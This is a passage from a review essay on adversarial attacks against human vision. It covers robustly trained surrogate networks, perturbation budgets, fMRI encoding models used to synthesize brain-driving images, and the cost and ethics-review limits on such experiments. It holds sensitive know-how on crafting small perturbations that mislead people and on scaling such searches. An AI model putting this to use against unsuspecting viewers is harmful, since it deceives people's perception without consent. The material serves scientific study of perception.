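People rarely misnamed the altered images when they saw them one at a time, even at 16 levels. The experiment showed that people are sensitive to these perturbations, but it did not produce adversarial examples for humans.

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two types of surrogate. Perturbations from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, biased people's choices by 1.5 points, and those from vision transformers by 2.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But when people chose directly between an image from each type, they clearly favoured the transformers' images as examples of the target category. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, which fits the view that people recognize things by shape.

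The researchers suggest that people are so much harder to sway than networks because they have richer visual experience, use vision for many purposes, grasp three-dimensional structure and have feedback connections in their brains. Each of these differences could make human representations more stable, but each would also make an ordinary network a poor guide to what sways a person. They therefore support the access explanation as much as the representation explanation.

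### Robustly trained surrogates

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested the surrogate's role directly by running the same gradient attack on four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three trained on adversarial examples with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Their 119 online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds at the centre of the screen, with no masking pattern afterwards, and then picked one of nine animal categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

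With perturbations of L2 size 30 from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's reports no longer named the original animal. When the attack targeted a chosen category, 60% of reports named it. The 11% expected from guessing is too high a baseline for comparison, because people made mistakes only 11.6% of the time on unaltered photographs, or about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong choices. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect.

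Random noise also had almost no effect. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that noise up to L2 size 30 raised the error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Blending the photograph with a real one of the target category, within the same budget, also failed to make people report that category. The attack also worked from other starting images. The target category made up 51% of reports when the attack started from photographs of the same animals from other collections, 55% when it started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from pure noise. The last two rates are easier to reach because, when a picture shows none of the nine animals, there is no correct button to compete with the target.

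The supplement also bears on the two explanations that Elsayed and colleagues had left open. With perturbations of L2 size 20, people's error rates hardly changed between 100 and 800 milliseconds of viewing. The surrogates were again networks that process an image in a single pass, and the perturbations were smaller than those used in 2018, averaging about 13 levels per value. Feedback connections had ample time to act but did not restore the original category. At these sizes, then, the choice of surrogate had limited the earlier attacks.

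The search used no human answers, and a batch of 100 images took at most five minutes on one graphics processor. A good enough surrogate avoids the problems of searching with human observers, whose answers are noisy, drift over time and are expensive to collect. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's best surrogate was good but imperfect. People needed a perturbation about twice as large to reach the same error rate as a second network with the surrogate's design and training but a different random start.

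### The crocodile conjecture and a common scale

Wichmann and Geirhos set a much stricter standard for human adversarial examples. Their crocodile conjecture states that no change of at most 0.01 per pixel value could make a person see a photograph of bananas as a crocodile, and they intend it to apply to any photograph and any category. They therefore do not count hard photographs, ambiguous pictures or visual illusions as adversarial examples, because these depend on specially chosen images, whereas an attack on a network can start from any picture.

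They also describe a test that would convince them, in which people would look straight at the altered image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The L-infinity budget would be 0.01.

Some of these studies limit the largest change to any single value and others limit the total change, measured as L2 size, so their budgets are hard to compare directly. The table converts them all to the scale of a 224 × 224 colour image. For limits on the largest change, it gives the largest L2 size an attacker could reach, which is about 388 times the limit and requires changing every value by the full amount. For L2 budgets, it gives the root-mean-square change.

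| Budget | Change per value | Levels out of 255 | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | at most 0.008 | at most 2 | at most 3.0 |
| Crocodile conjecture | at most 0.010 | at most 2.6 | at most 3.9 |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 10% of reports reach the target | 0.023 on average | 5.9 | 9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | at most 0.063 | at most 16 | at most 24 |
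| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 60% of reports reach the target | 0.077 on average | 20 | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues | at most 0.125 | at most 32 | at most 49 |

According to the demonstration page for *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacks on networks typically use L2 budgets of 3 or less, while two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart.

No result so far contradicts the conjecture. The 200-millisecond experiment comes close to the viewing conditions that Wichmann and Geirhos ask for, but its main results used perturbations nearly eight times the largest L2 size they allow. Even the perturbations at which a tenth of reports matched the target were more than twice that limit. They were also roughly 80 times the change per value that the best gradient attack of Brendel and colleagues needed to make ResNet-50 give any wrong label. The criteria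 differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Changes within the crocodile budget can still influence perception, though. The smallest perturbations used by Veerabadran and colleagues fit inside it and shifted side-by-side choices by two points. This is consistent with the conjecture, which rules out only a change of category at that size.

The proposed test must also allow for lapses. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo estimated that lapses occurred on 4.9% of trials on average, and corrected their results for them. With two buttons, random answers at that rate would produce about 2.5% "crocodile" answers to an untouched photograph of bananas. To be convincing, an altered image would have to get the answer "crocodile" on most trials, or at least on many more than a control image does.

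An L2 limit also lets an attacker make large changes to a small part of a photograph. With a limit of 30, the attacker can turn 300 colour pixels from black to white, enough to fill a square 17 pixels wide. At half that contrast, the square could be about 35 pixels wide, which is enough room to paint a small eye or beak in the right place. An L-infinity limit of 0.01 prevents this, because no pixel may change by more than a hundredth of the full range.

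### Whether the picture itself has changed

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what an attacker can do with a large L2 budget. They replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple, using a change of L2 size 19, and a hermit crab in another with a strawberry, using a change of size 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They also cite a pattern of at most 16 levels that can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. A person who sees the edited goldfinch photograph and answers "pineapple" is correct. The pineapple and strawberry edits are both smaller than the L2 size of 30 at which people misnamed most of the animals, so those people may have correctly named what the altered images showed.

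They also argue more broadly that no simple norm separates changes that matter from changes that don't. An ideal distance measure would always place two pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one, so building the measure is as hard as solving the whole recognition problem.

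A network can also be too stable, keeping its answer when an image has changed enough for people to label it differently. Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits by up to 0.4 per pixel and asked 40 people to label them. An automatic method changed the label that people agreed on for 37% of digits, and one of the researchers, editing by hand, changed it for 88%. They then tested the hand-edited digits on a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer under any change of that size for at least 87% of test digits. The network kept its original answers, so it matched people's labels on only 12% of the hand-edited digits.

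Elsayed and colleagues met this objection by treating the judgement of someone with unlimited time as the correct answer, so a person who erred after a brief glimpse had made a real mistake. This standard is harder to apply to the images from robustly trained networks, because people kept misnaming them when they looked for longer. That makes the effect more important in practice, but it also means that a longer look no longer shows the first answer to be wrong. The only standard left is what was in front of the camera, which in this case was a dog.

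Attacks designed only for networks can also fool people. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a network that correctly labelled 73.7% of 10,000 small photographs under a standard set of attacks that changed pixel values by up to 8 levels. Three members of the research team then labelled the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the network. They did 25% worse on these images, on average, than on the unaltered versions.

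The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that too few of the four judges could recognize the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. If people labelled all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%. The team's projections for ever larger networks and training sets also level off at about 90%.

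Three judges who worked on the project are a small and unusual sample, and the photographs are so tiny that some were hard to recognize even before they were perturbed. Still, perturbations designed only to fool a robustly trained network also misled people, which fits the finding that such networks make better surrogates.

Bartoldson and colleagues want to remove invalid images from robustness tests, on the grounds that the correct label no longer applies to them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo treat images of much the same kind as evidence that human perception is less stable than researchers had assumed. Who counts as mistaken depends on which description is used. The access and representation explanations differ over how large a change is needed to alter people's answers, and that size is the same under either description.

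The results at L2 size 30 partly support both explanations. The large budget explains why success was possible, but images from the standard network failed with the same budget, so the difference came entirely from the attacker's information. The successful images also contain features that people can recognize as belonging to the target animal, as the representation explanation predicts for any perturbation that works.

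The only image editing that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared with the network's changes was blending two photographs, which is a very clumsy method. A comparison with human editors would help to settle how much of the effect is ordinary image editing. The researcher who altered digits by hand did far better than the automatic method, and artists could try the same on photographs, for example by turning a dog into a frog within a fixed L2 limit. If they succeeded with a change of L2 size 30, the network's images would seem comparable to competent retouching. If the network needed only a fraction of the change that any artist did, its images would be exploiting a sensitivity that people do not know they have.

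### What a failed transfer attack can show

The smallest perturbation that would change a person's answer has some size s. If the category boundary is flat and the surrogate's direction has a cosine of c with the best direction, a perturbation along the surrogate's direction must have size s/c to change the answer. An experiment measures only this ratio, so a person with very stable representations (large s) can give the same result as a person whom the surrogate describes badly (small c). Images from the standard network failed at L2 size 30 because c was small, as the robustly trained networks later showed. Anyone who had treated that failure as a measurement of s would have greatly overestimated human robustness.

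The same uncertainty applies to the best surrogate so far. People needed twice as much perturbation as a sibling network did. They may be twice as robust as that network, or equally robust but half as well matched to the surrogate. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo therefore describe their success rates as lower bounds.

The ratio also shows how much better a surrogate would have to be to threaten the crocodile conjecture. At present, a tenth of reports reach the target at L2 size 9. A perfect surrogate would achieve this at size 3.9 if the present one has a cosine of about 0.43 with the person's most sensitive direction, and at a smaller size if the cosine is lower. Nobody has measured this cosine, but 0.43 would already be a close match in 150,528 dimensions, so there could be plenty of room for improvement. Refuting the conjecture would take more than this. Its budget limits the change to each value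 to 0.01, so a perturbation reaches size 3.9 only by changing every value by the full amount, and it would have to persuade most observers instead of a tenth.

There is slight evidence that the gains are levelling off. The networks trained with budgets of 3 and 10 passed 10% at similar sizes, 9 and 11, while the network trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective. But all the networks have the same design and training photographs, so they probably share blind spots too. A different kind of surrogate might do better.

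Reznik and colleagues used their 1,008 images, each built to make two of four robustly trained networks disagree, to measure how far such networks' categories are from people's. On the images built to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people who judged an image agreed, the networks did no better than chance.

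Scores near 50% are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem, because the four scores had to average 50%. The two networks in a pair always disagreed and people had only two options, so exactly one network was right each time. The main finding is that none of the four scored far above the others, although one could have. In a simulation where one network's preferences matched people's, that network predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of choices.

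Images that did not target the network under test provide better evidence of a general mismatch. On those images, the four networks predicted 64.6% to 72.0% of choices. Another 17 robust networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The networks' accuracy under attack was not clearly related to how well they matched people, so an attacker can't find the best surrogate by choosing the most robust network.

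These results are compatible with the success of robust surrogates on photographs. Robust training constrains a network's outputs only in a small region around each training photograph. Reznik and colleagues made their images from scratch, with no requirement to stay near any photograph, so they tested the networks on images where training had constrained the outputs little. A network could predict fairly well how people respond to small changes in a picture of a dog and still have a boundary between dogs and lions that differs from any person's.

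The drop from about 68% to 50% when a network became the target reflects weaknesses particular to that network, which images built for other networks mostly did not exploit. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that biological visual systems may also have individual weaknesses, hidden because experimenters can hardly target one person. If so, transfer attacks on people may miss these individual weaknesses and find only those that people share with the surrogate.

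Networks could help estimate how much this matters. On the images that Reznik and colleagues made, two of the 17 additional networks agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as a network agreed with a person. Researchers could therefore attack one robust network using another as the surrogate, and compare the perturbation they need with the smallest one they can find with white-box access. If transfer made the perturbation three times as large, a similar correction would reduce the human figure of 9 to 3, which is inside the L2 range of the crocodile budget. The correction for people could be larger or smaller, because agreement about categories is only a rough substitute for agreement about gradients.

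## Models of human brain activity as stand-ins for the brain

The surrogates that misled people in those experiments were trained on photographs, without any measurements of a human brain. Researchers can also fit a surrogate to human brain activity, as others have with monkeys' neurons, and they can measure that activity without surgery. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks typically 2 to 3 millimetres wide, and measures each one every second or two.

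An encoding model fitted to these measurements gives an attacker all four advantages they lack against a human, but only against the model. How much this helps in attacking a human depends on how accurately the model predicts the brain's responses to optimized images.

### Fitting an encoding model and running it in reverse

*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) used one of the simplest methods. It started with Inception V3, a network trained to label photographs, and brain scans of six people who had watched two hours of film clips.

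1. They ran each frame through the network, recorded the activity in 21 layers and condensed it to about 78,000 numbers, called features.
2. They averaged the features over every two seconds to match the pace of the scans, and allowed for delays of 2, 4 and 6 seconds because blood flow lags behind neural activity.
3. For each voxel, they found the weights on the features that best predicted its response, using ridge regression:

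β = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Each row of X holds the features for one two-second interval, y holds the voxel's responses, I is the identity matrix, and α sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty is essential because two hours of film give only 3,600 intervals to determine at least 78,000 weights. If the clips provide no information about a combination of features, the penalty sets its weight to zero, regardless of how the brain would respond to it.

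The weights act as an extra layer on top of the network, so the predicted response has an exact gradient. To target a whole region, Shinkle and Lescroart combined the weights of its voxels and subtracted the average weights of all five regions they studied, which favours features specific to the target. They changed a plain grey picture over 2,500 gradient steps. Before each step they made small random changes to the picture's position, rotation and scale, to discourage patterns that work only in one position.

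Other researchers add a generator, a network trained to produce natural-looking pictures, and search among the pictures it can make. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) used a method called NeuroGen, whose generator takes one of 1,000 categories and a list of random numbers. NeuroGen makes 100 pictures per category, picks the categories with the highest predicted responses, and then adjusts the random numbers by gradient ascent to raise the predicted response.

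Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. In *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023), the encoding model guides these steps towards pictures with a high predicted response. When Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach for video in *NEvo*, the results scored below the average natural video. They had more success with a genetic search over written descriptions, which a video generator turned into two-second clips.

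A generator keeps the search away from meaningless textures, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the picture shows a face, that may be because the generator makes faces well. A generator, like the smooth templates of reverse correlation, could also hide a weakness to intricate, meaningless-looking patterns.

### What happened in the scanner

Gu and colleagues tested their images on new people. They fitted their models to the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 scanning sessions, and averaged the eight models' predictions. They targeted three brain regions: one that responds most to faces, one to bodies and one to written words. For each region, they made 40 images with the highest predicted response they could reach and 40 with an average predicted response. They also chose two matching sets from 72,000 photographs.

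Six new participants viewed all 480 pictures. In all three regions, the "maximum" images produced a higher measured response than the "average" ones. But the synthetic images did no better than the best photographs in the face and body regions and did worse in the word region, probably because the generator could not write readable text. The images worked better in people and regions whose responses the model predicted more accurately.

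Gu and colleagues then adjusted the model to each participant and brought all six back for a second session, with new images aimed at one face region, FFA1. For each participant, the table shows how much higher, in standard deviations, the measured response was to synthetic images made for that person. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Face region, from early to late processing | Compared with images made for the group | Compared with images made for other participants |
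|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| FFA1 (the target) | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| FFA2 | 0.08 | 0.11* |
| Medial temporal face area | 0.21* | 0.18* |
| Anterior temporal face area | 0.12 | 0.13* |

Personalizing the images had no clear effect in the region they were meant to activate and only small effects in later regions. The personalization amounted to one round of the daily loop that Guo and colleagues ran on a monkey for six days.

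In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate images targeting the amygdala. They took 65 photographs with predicted responses close to zero and optimized each twice, once to raise the response and once to lower it. In six new participants, the raised versions drew clearly stronger responses than the original photographs (p < 0.001). The lowered versions drew weaker responses on average, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Neither set differed reliably from the most or least activating photographs that the brain model had picked from the same 72,000.

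The optimized pictures also no longer resembled the photographs they came from. Those optimized to raise the response mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and those optimized to lower it showed buildings and vehicles. With no limit on how much a picture could change, the search had replaced its subject, and an experimenter could have produced the same response by choosing pictures from a large photo library.

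Shinkle and Lescroart's images, made without a generator, are closer to what an attacker would use. In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to images made for them than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. Images based on the average of four people's models also had this effect in three regions when four other people viewed them. But the researchers compared the synthetic images only with one another, so the results don't show whether they activate a region more than a good photograph does.

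Many studies predict brain responses without measuring them. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method changes the activity of a body-selective region by +0.96 or −0.81 standard deviations, compared with +1.16 and −0.67 for an older method. Both sets of figures come from a network that predicts brain responses, and nobody in the study viewed the pictures in a scanner.

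### A predicted super-face from one graphics card

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a much larger encoding model that predicts activity across the whole cortex from video, sound and text. The model was trained on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and tested on 695 others. On the cleanest test data, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for a typical participant's own scan. It also predicted that faces, places, bodies and written characters would each produce the strongest responses in the regions known to specialize in them.

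Meta, where the researchers work, has published the model's parameters, so anyone can compute its gradients. Bladon and Bent (2026) did so in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, without a generator. They adjusted a 64 × 64 grey pattern to minimize

loss = −(mean response in the target) + (mean response elsewhere) + 0.001 · ‖S‖²,

where both responses are predictions and S lists the strengths of the waves that make up the pattern. The second term penalizes pictures that excite the whole cortex, and the third discourages fine texture. Each run took 3,000 gradient steps, and they ran five per region on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

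The best pattern for the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, contained recognizable eyes, noses and mouths. Its predicted response was 0.339 standard deviations, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. The predicted response was 0.039 for a line drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise.

A search like this would be impractical in a scanner. The pattern has 4,096 adjustable numbers. At three seconds per picture, the rate Gu and colleagues used, changing each number once would take 3.4 hours and would produce one gradient if the measurements had no noise. A full run of 3,000 steps would take more than 10,000 hours.

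Nobody has tested the fourfold increase in a brain, and it is measured against a single photograph, when other faces might score higher. Bladon and Bent also found signs that the optimizer was exploiting the model. When they allowed colour, the predicted response was almost the same, at 0.343, but the picture had a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. They attribute part of its score to adversarial directions in the video network that supplies TRIBE's features. This difference between the pictures can't be detected from their scores, and the highest-scoring run was not clearly the most face-like.

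The face area may respond more to such patterns than to any photograph. In monkeys, altered pictures produced responses at IT sites well above those to the category each site normally responds to most. But in the human face area, Gu and colleagues' optimized faces did no better than the best photographs, although their generator may have been unable to produce the most effective patterns. Researchers could settle this in one session by showing people the grey patterns, the coloured ones and the face photographs with the highest predicted responses. If the patterns did not produce stronger measured responses than the photographs, their predicted advantage was an error in the model.

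### Scans of people viewing images that fool networks

In other studies, researchers attacked an ordinary image network and scanned people while they looked at the resulting images. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) showed 14 people 48 pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. The pictures appeared in four versions: unaltered, with random noise, and with perturbations from two gradient attacks that made the network VGG19 answer "gibbon". Participants judged whether each picture belonged to the same broad category, animate or inanimate, as the one before. They were right 97.5% of the time for unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise.

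Half of the pictures showed human or animal faces, which would still count as animate if someone mistook them for a gibbon. The task could therefore reveal a successful attack only on the other half.

Han and colleagues also measured which pictures produced similar patterns of activity in the brain and which did so in the network. In several visual areas, the brain's similarities for the attacked pictures weakly matched the network's for the unaltered ones. The researchers suggest that the early visual cortex registers the perturbations and that a later stage corrects for them. But the brain's similarities for the unaltered pictures did not reliably match the network's for the same pictures, although that should have been the easiest match to find. With only two showings of each version, noise in the scans could explain much of these results.

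In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) made two images for each of 40 photographs. One was a slightly altered version that the network AlexNet mislabelled. The other looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence. In all three people they scanned, activity throughout the visual areas followed human perception. The altered photographs produced patterns like those of the originals, and the noise images mostly did not.

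Of 120 encoding models fitted to the responses to ordinary photographs using AlexNet's features, 113 also predicted responses to the altered photographs better than chance, but 111 failed on the noise images. Searching without a generator is therefore risky, because the search can easily end up among images that look nothing like the ones used to fit the model.

Both studies used perturbations designed for standard networks, and such perturbations also have little effect on people's answers. The studies show that perturbations that fool AlexNet or VGG19 do not fool the brain, but not how the brain would respond to an attack designed for it. Zhang and colleagues also rejected a set of subtler perturbations because they thought the comparison would be meaningless if people could hardly see the changes. Yet IT sites in monkeys responded to changes too small for people to notice reliably, so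 the rejected images would have been a good test of whether the human cortex does the same.

### How much access the models restore

In the image-based models above, and in TRIBE v2, researchers fit only the later stages to brain scans. The network that processes the pixels was trained on pictures or films and stays fixed. Every gradient still passes through that network, including along any directions that affect the network but not people. In monkeys, robustly trained and standard networks predicted neurons' responses about equally well, but images made with the robust network controlled the neurons much better. Replacing the fixed network with a robustly trained one might therefore help an attacker more than collecting many more scans.

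A 2-millimetre fMRI voxel in cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and its signal roughly reflects their combined activity. If a perturbation excites half of them and quiets the other half, the signal may hardly change, even if the pattern of activity within the voxel resembles the response to a different object. An encoding model trained on these signals can therefore learn only the sensitivities that neighbouring neurons share.

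Optimizing images against a brain in a scanner is slow. In d'Ascoli and colleagues' simulations, the response peaks five seconds after a picture appears. Gu and colleagues write that it would be difficult to choose each new image from the brain's response to the last, and they did all their optimization between sessions. Faster analysis is becoming possible. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) describes a training session and a real-time session with one participant, who was also one of the researchers. A loop that refits the model overnight can wait for the analysis, but it still needs many responses. At three seconds per picture, collecting the 100,000 samples that Guo and colleagues had by their sixth day would take 83 hours in the scanner.

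Brain responses to the same images differ between people. In Gu and colleagues' study, the correlation between two people's responses in a target region ranged from 0 to 0.35. Noisy scans lower these figures, but most people's responses agreed better with their own on a second viewing than with other people's, so some of the difference is real. After further training on at most an hour of a person's scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a simple model fitted to that person from scratch. Nobody has shown, however, that images designed with the adapted model control that person's brain any better.

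Chen and colleagues warn that their search may exploit the model's errors on unfamiliar images. To guard against this, they designed each picture with one encoding model and checked it with another built on a different network. This catches errors peculiar to the first model. But both models learned from the same eight people's responses to the same photographs, so they may make the same errors on pictures unlike those.

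Even perfect control over a brain region's activity would not be enough to make a person misperceive a picture. A picture can excite the face area because it contains a face, and the person then correctly reports a face. An attacker needs a picture without a face that activates the brain as a face would, and that activity must also determine the person's answer. None of the scanner experiments with synthesized images limited how far an image could depart from a photograph or tested whether people misnamed it.

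A direct test would take photographs that a person names correctly and make two altered versions of each within the same L2 limit, one using a robustly trained network and the other using the same network fitted to that person's brain scans. The person would then name the altered pictures in the scanner. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo changed most people's answers with a robustly trained network and no brain data, so the fitted network would have to change more answers to justify the scanning. If it moved the brain's response further towards the wrong category without changing more answers than the unfitted network, the extra movement would be in activity that the person's decision doesn't depend on.

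## Cost, fatigue, consent and ethics review

Whatever surrogate a researcher uses, the final test of an attack on human vision is to show pictures to people, which means paying them, keeping them alert and getting their consent. Internal noise and the lack of gradients hamper anyone who attacks human vision, but a rich attacker can afford the wages, and many attackers are not bound by the rules on consent. If cost and ethics rules are the main reason that nobody has fooled people with small perturbations, the lack of such a result reflects the limits on laboratory research more than the properties of human vision.

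### Wages and hours

Reznik and colleagues' participants completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes at $12 an hour, so each trial cost about 2 cents before the recruitment platform's fees. The table uses that price and pace to estimate the cost and duration of the researchers' evolutionary search of up to 11,000 images, and of collecting the numbers of answers needed, according to query theory, for one gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.5.

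| Search | Answers | Wages | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dimensions, answers always right | 52 | $1 | 5 minutes |
| 100 dimensions, answers right 55% of the time | 5,200 | $100 | 8.5 hours |
| Evolutionary search for one image | 11,000 | $220 | 18 hours |
| Full image, answers always right | 79,000 | $1,600 | 130 hours |
| Full image, answers right 55% of the time | 7.9 million | $155,000 | 13,000 hours |
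| Full image, errors concentrated near the boundary | 119 million | $2.3 million | 195,000 hours |

Usable answers cost more, because some trials were only checks or repeats. If the researchers paid all 64 people, including the four they excluded, they spent $256 on wages for the 10,080 judgements they analysed, or 2.5 cents each. That would raise every figure in the wages column by about 29%. Vondrick and colleagues paid their online workers far less, 10 cents per 100 images, and at that rate 7.9 million answers would cost $7,900.

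A well-funded laboratory or company could pay $155,000, and 13,000 people working at the same time could supply all 7.9 million answers in an hour. The evolutionary search is harder to divide among people because each generation of 22 candidates depends on the answers to the last. Even so, 22 people who each judged one candidate per generation, at six seconds a trial, could finish 500 generations in about 50 minutes if nobody kept the others waiting. The wages would be the same as for one person working 18 hours.

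Paying more does not speed up a search on one particular person. The 13,000 hours needed to estimate one gradient at one image amount to six and a half years of full-time work, or 35 years at an hour a day, and the observer would change long before the end. Spreading the trials across a crowd avoids this problem but misses weaknesses peculiar to one person. An attacker can find those only if the search space is small. The 8.5-hour and 18-hour searches are feasible, since White and Burge's observers each completed 20,000 trials.

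### Tired and inattentive observers

Nobody seems to have measured how accuracy and lapses change over many hours of judging perturbed images. Most online experiments are too short to show such changes. Each participant completed 104 trials in Veerabadran and colleagues' online experiments, and between 140 and 950 in their laboratory experiment. Reznik and colleagues put their 30 repeated trials at the end of the session, so the inconsistency they measured may partly reflect tiredness as well as internal noise.

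The effect of fatigue is easier to calculate than when it begins. If an observer guesses at random on a share λ of trials, the attacker needs 1/(1 − λ)² times as many answers, which is 1.56 times as many at 20% and 4 times as many at 50%. An attacker with a crowd would replace tired people well before they guessed half the time, because a fresh person provides four times as much information as someone at that point for the same wage. An attacker with a single observer has to let that person rest. At two hours a day, the 18-hour search takes nine days, which gives the observer time to learn and to remember the pictures.

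Researchers deal with inattention mainly by excluding participants. Veerabadran and colleagues included eight catch trials with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered image of a cat or of a dog is more cat-like. In most of their online experiments one mistake ended the session, and in one experiment two mistakes did. Someone who guessed on every trial would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. But someone who guessed on a tenth of trials would pass under the stricter rule 66% of the time and under the looser one 94%.

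Some of the remaining participants are therefore mildly inattentive. This has little effect on the results. If 10% of answers were guesses, a true preference of 56% would appear as 55.4%. Veerabadran and colleagues also call inattention a minor reason for the weak human response.

Excluding people for inconsistent answers, as Reznik and colleagues did in part, may introduce the opposite error by removing some careful observers whose answers vary unusually widely, along with the careless ones. Both kinds of screening also leave out the distracted viewers an attacker would meet outside the laboratory. Elsayed and colleagues' brief-glimpse experiment suggests that people who barely look at a picture are easier to mislead.

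### What ethics review allows

In the United States, the main rules, known as the Common Rule, appear in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). They apply to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates. An institutional review board must approve each study unless it is exempt. The board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. The online edition of the regulations, eCFR's *Title 45* (2026), still listed the same sections in June 2026.

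The consent section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to explain the study's purpose, expected length, procedures and any foreseeable risks, and to tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty. Several other provisions depend on whether a study involves only minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests.

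Many experiments with altered photographs would qualify for an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the procedure must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting effect. Anonymous answers satisfy the exemption's privacy conditions. If the researchers mislead participants about the purpose, the exemption applies only if participants agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

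Recommendations from an advisory committee, published by the US health department (HHS, 2017), explain how to apply these terms. "Brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. Boredom is acceptable. The exemption does not cover sensors on the body, including those for recording brain waves (EEG), however low the risk. In one of the committee's examples of an exempt study, which resembles a vision experiment, people rest their chins on a support and look at photographs of faces while a camera records their eye movements. The committee also advises researchers to consider debriefing (explaining a deception afterwards).

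The table applies these rules to the kinds of experiments an attacker of human perception would want to run. Boards decide case by case, so the second column lists only likely outcomes.

| Experiment on adults | Likely treatment under the Common Rule |
|---|---|
| Naming altered photographs online for 20 minutes, with consent | Exempt |
| The same task with a false description of its purpose | Exempt only if participants agree beforehand to be misled |
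| An 18-hour search on one volunteer over several days | Needs review; a board could approve it |
| The same search with EEG or brain scans | Needs review, even if it is short |
| Altered photographs placed in people's news feeds without notice | Needs review and a waiver of consent |
| Altered road signs or medical scans in real use | Very unlikely to win approval, because a mistake could injure someone |

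A board can waive consent only if the study involves minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm participants' rights or welfare. If the study uses identifiable private information, the researchers must need it in identifiable form to do the work. Where appropriate, they also have to inform participants afterwards. A study that alters photographs of cats to look slightly more like dogs might meet these conditions, but one that alters road signs would involve more than minimal risk.

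Lasting effects on vision are harder to classify. The McCollough effect, a faint tint seen on striped patterns, can last for months, and a review board would have to decide whether it counts as significant and adverse.

These rules don't prevent the most informative experiments on the access explanation. Testing a volunteer with their own classification image would probably need a board's approval, because nine hours of trials would take more than one day, but the risk is small and the volunteer would know what was happening. The lack of such an experiment is therefore poor evidence that ethics review prevents it.

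A volunteer's right to stop makes a search aimed at one person fragile. If the volunteer leaves halfway, the researcher loses the only source of answers about that person's individual sensitivities. A search that uses many people can continue with the next recruit.

Consent matters more for tests of unsuspecting people. Participants who know that pictures may be altered might look more carefully and so seem more robust than people in ordinary life. Researchers can hide the purpose if participants agree to this beforehand, but even that agreement warns them to expect something odd. After debriefing, participants can no longer join a similar experiment without knowing what it is about.

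### Two experiments without consent

Researchers have tested people at scale without their consent in two well-documented experiments. One hid posts from users' news feeds and the other tried to change people's opinions with written arguments, so neither attacked perception with small perturbations.

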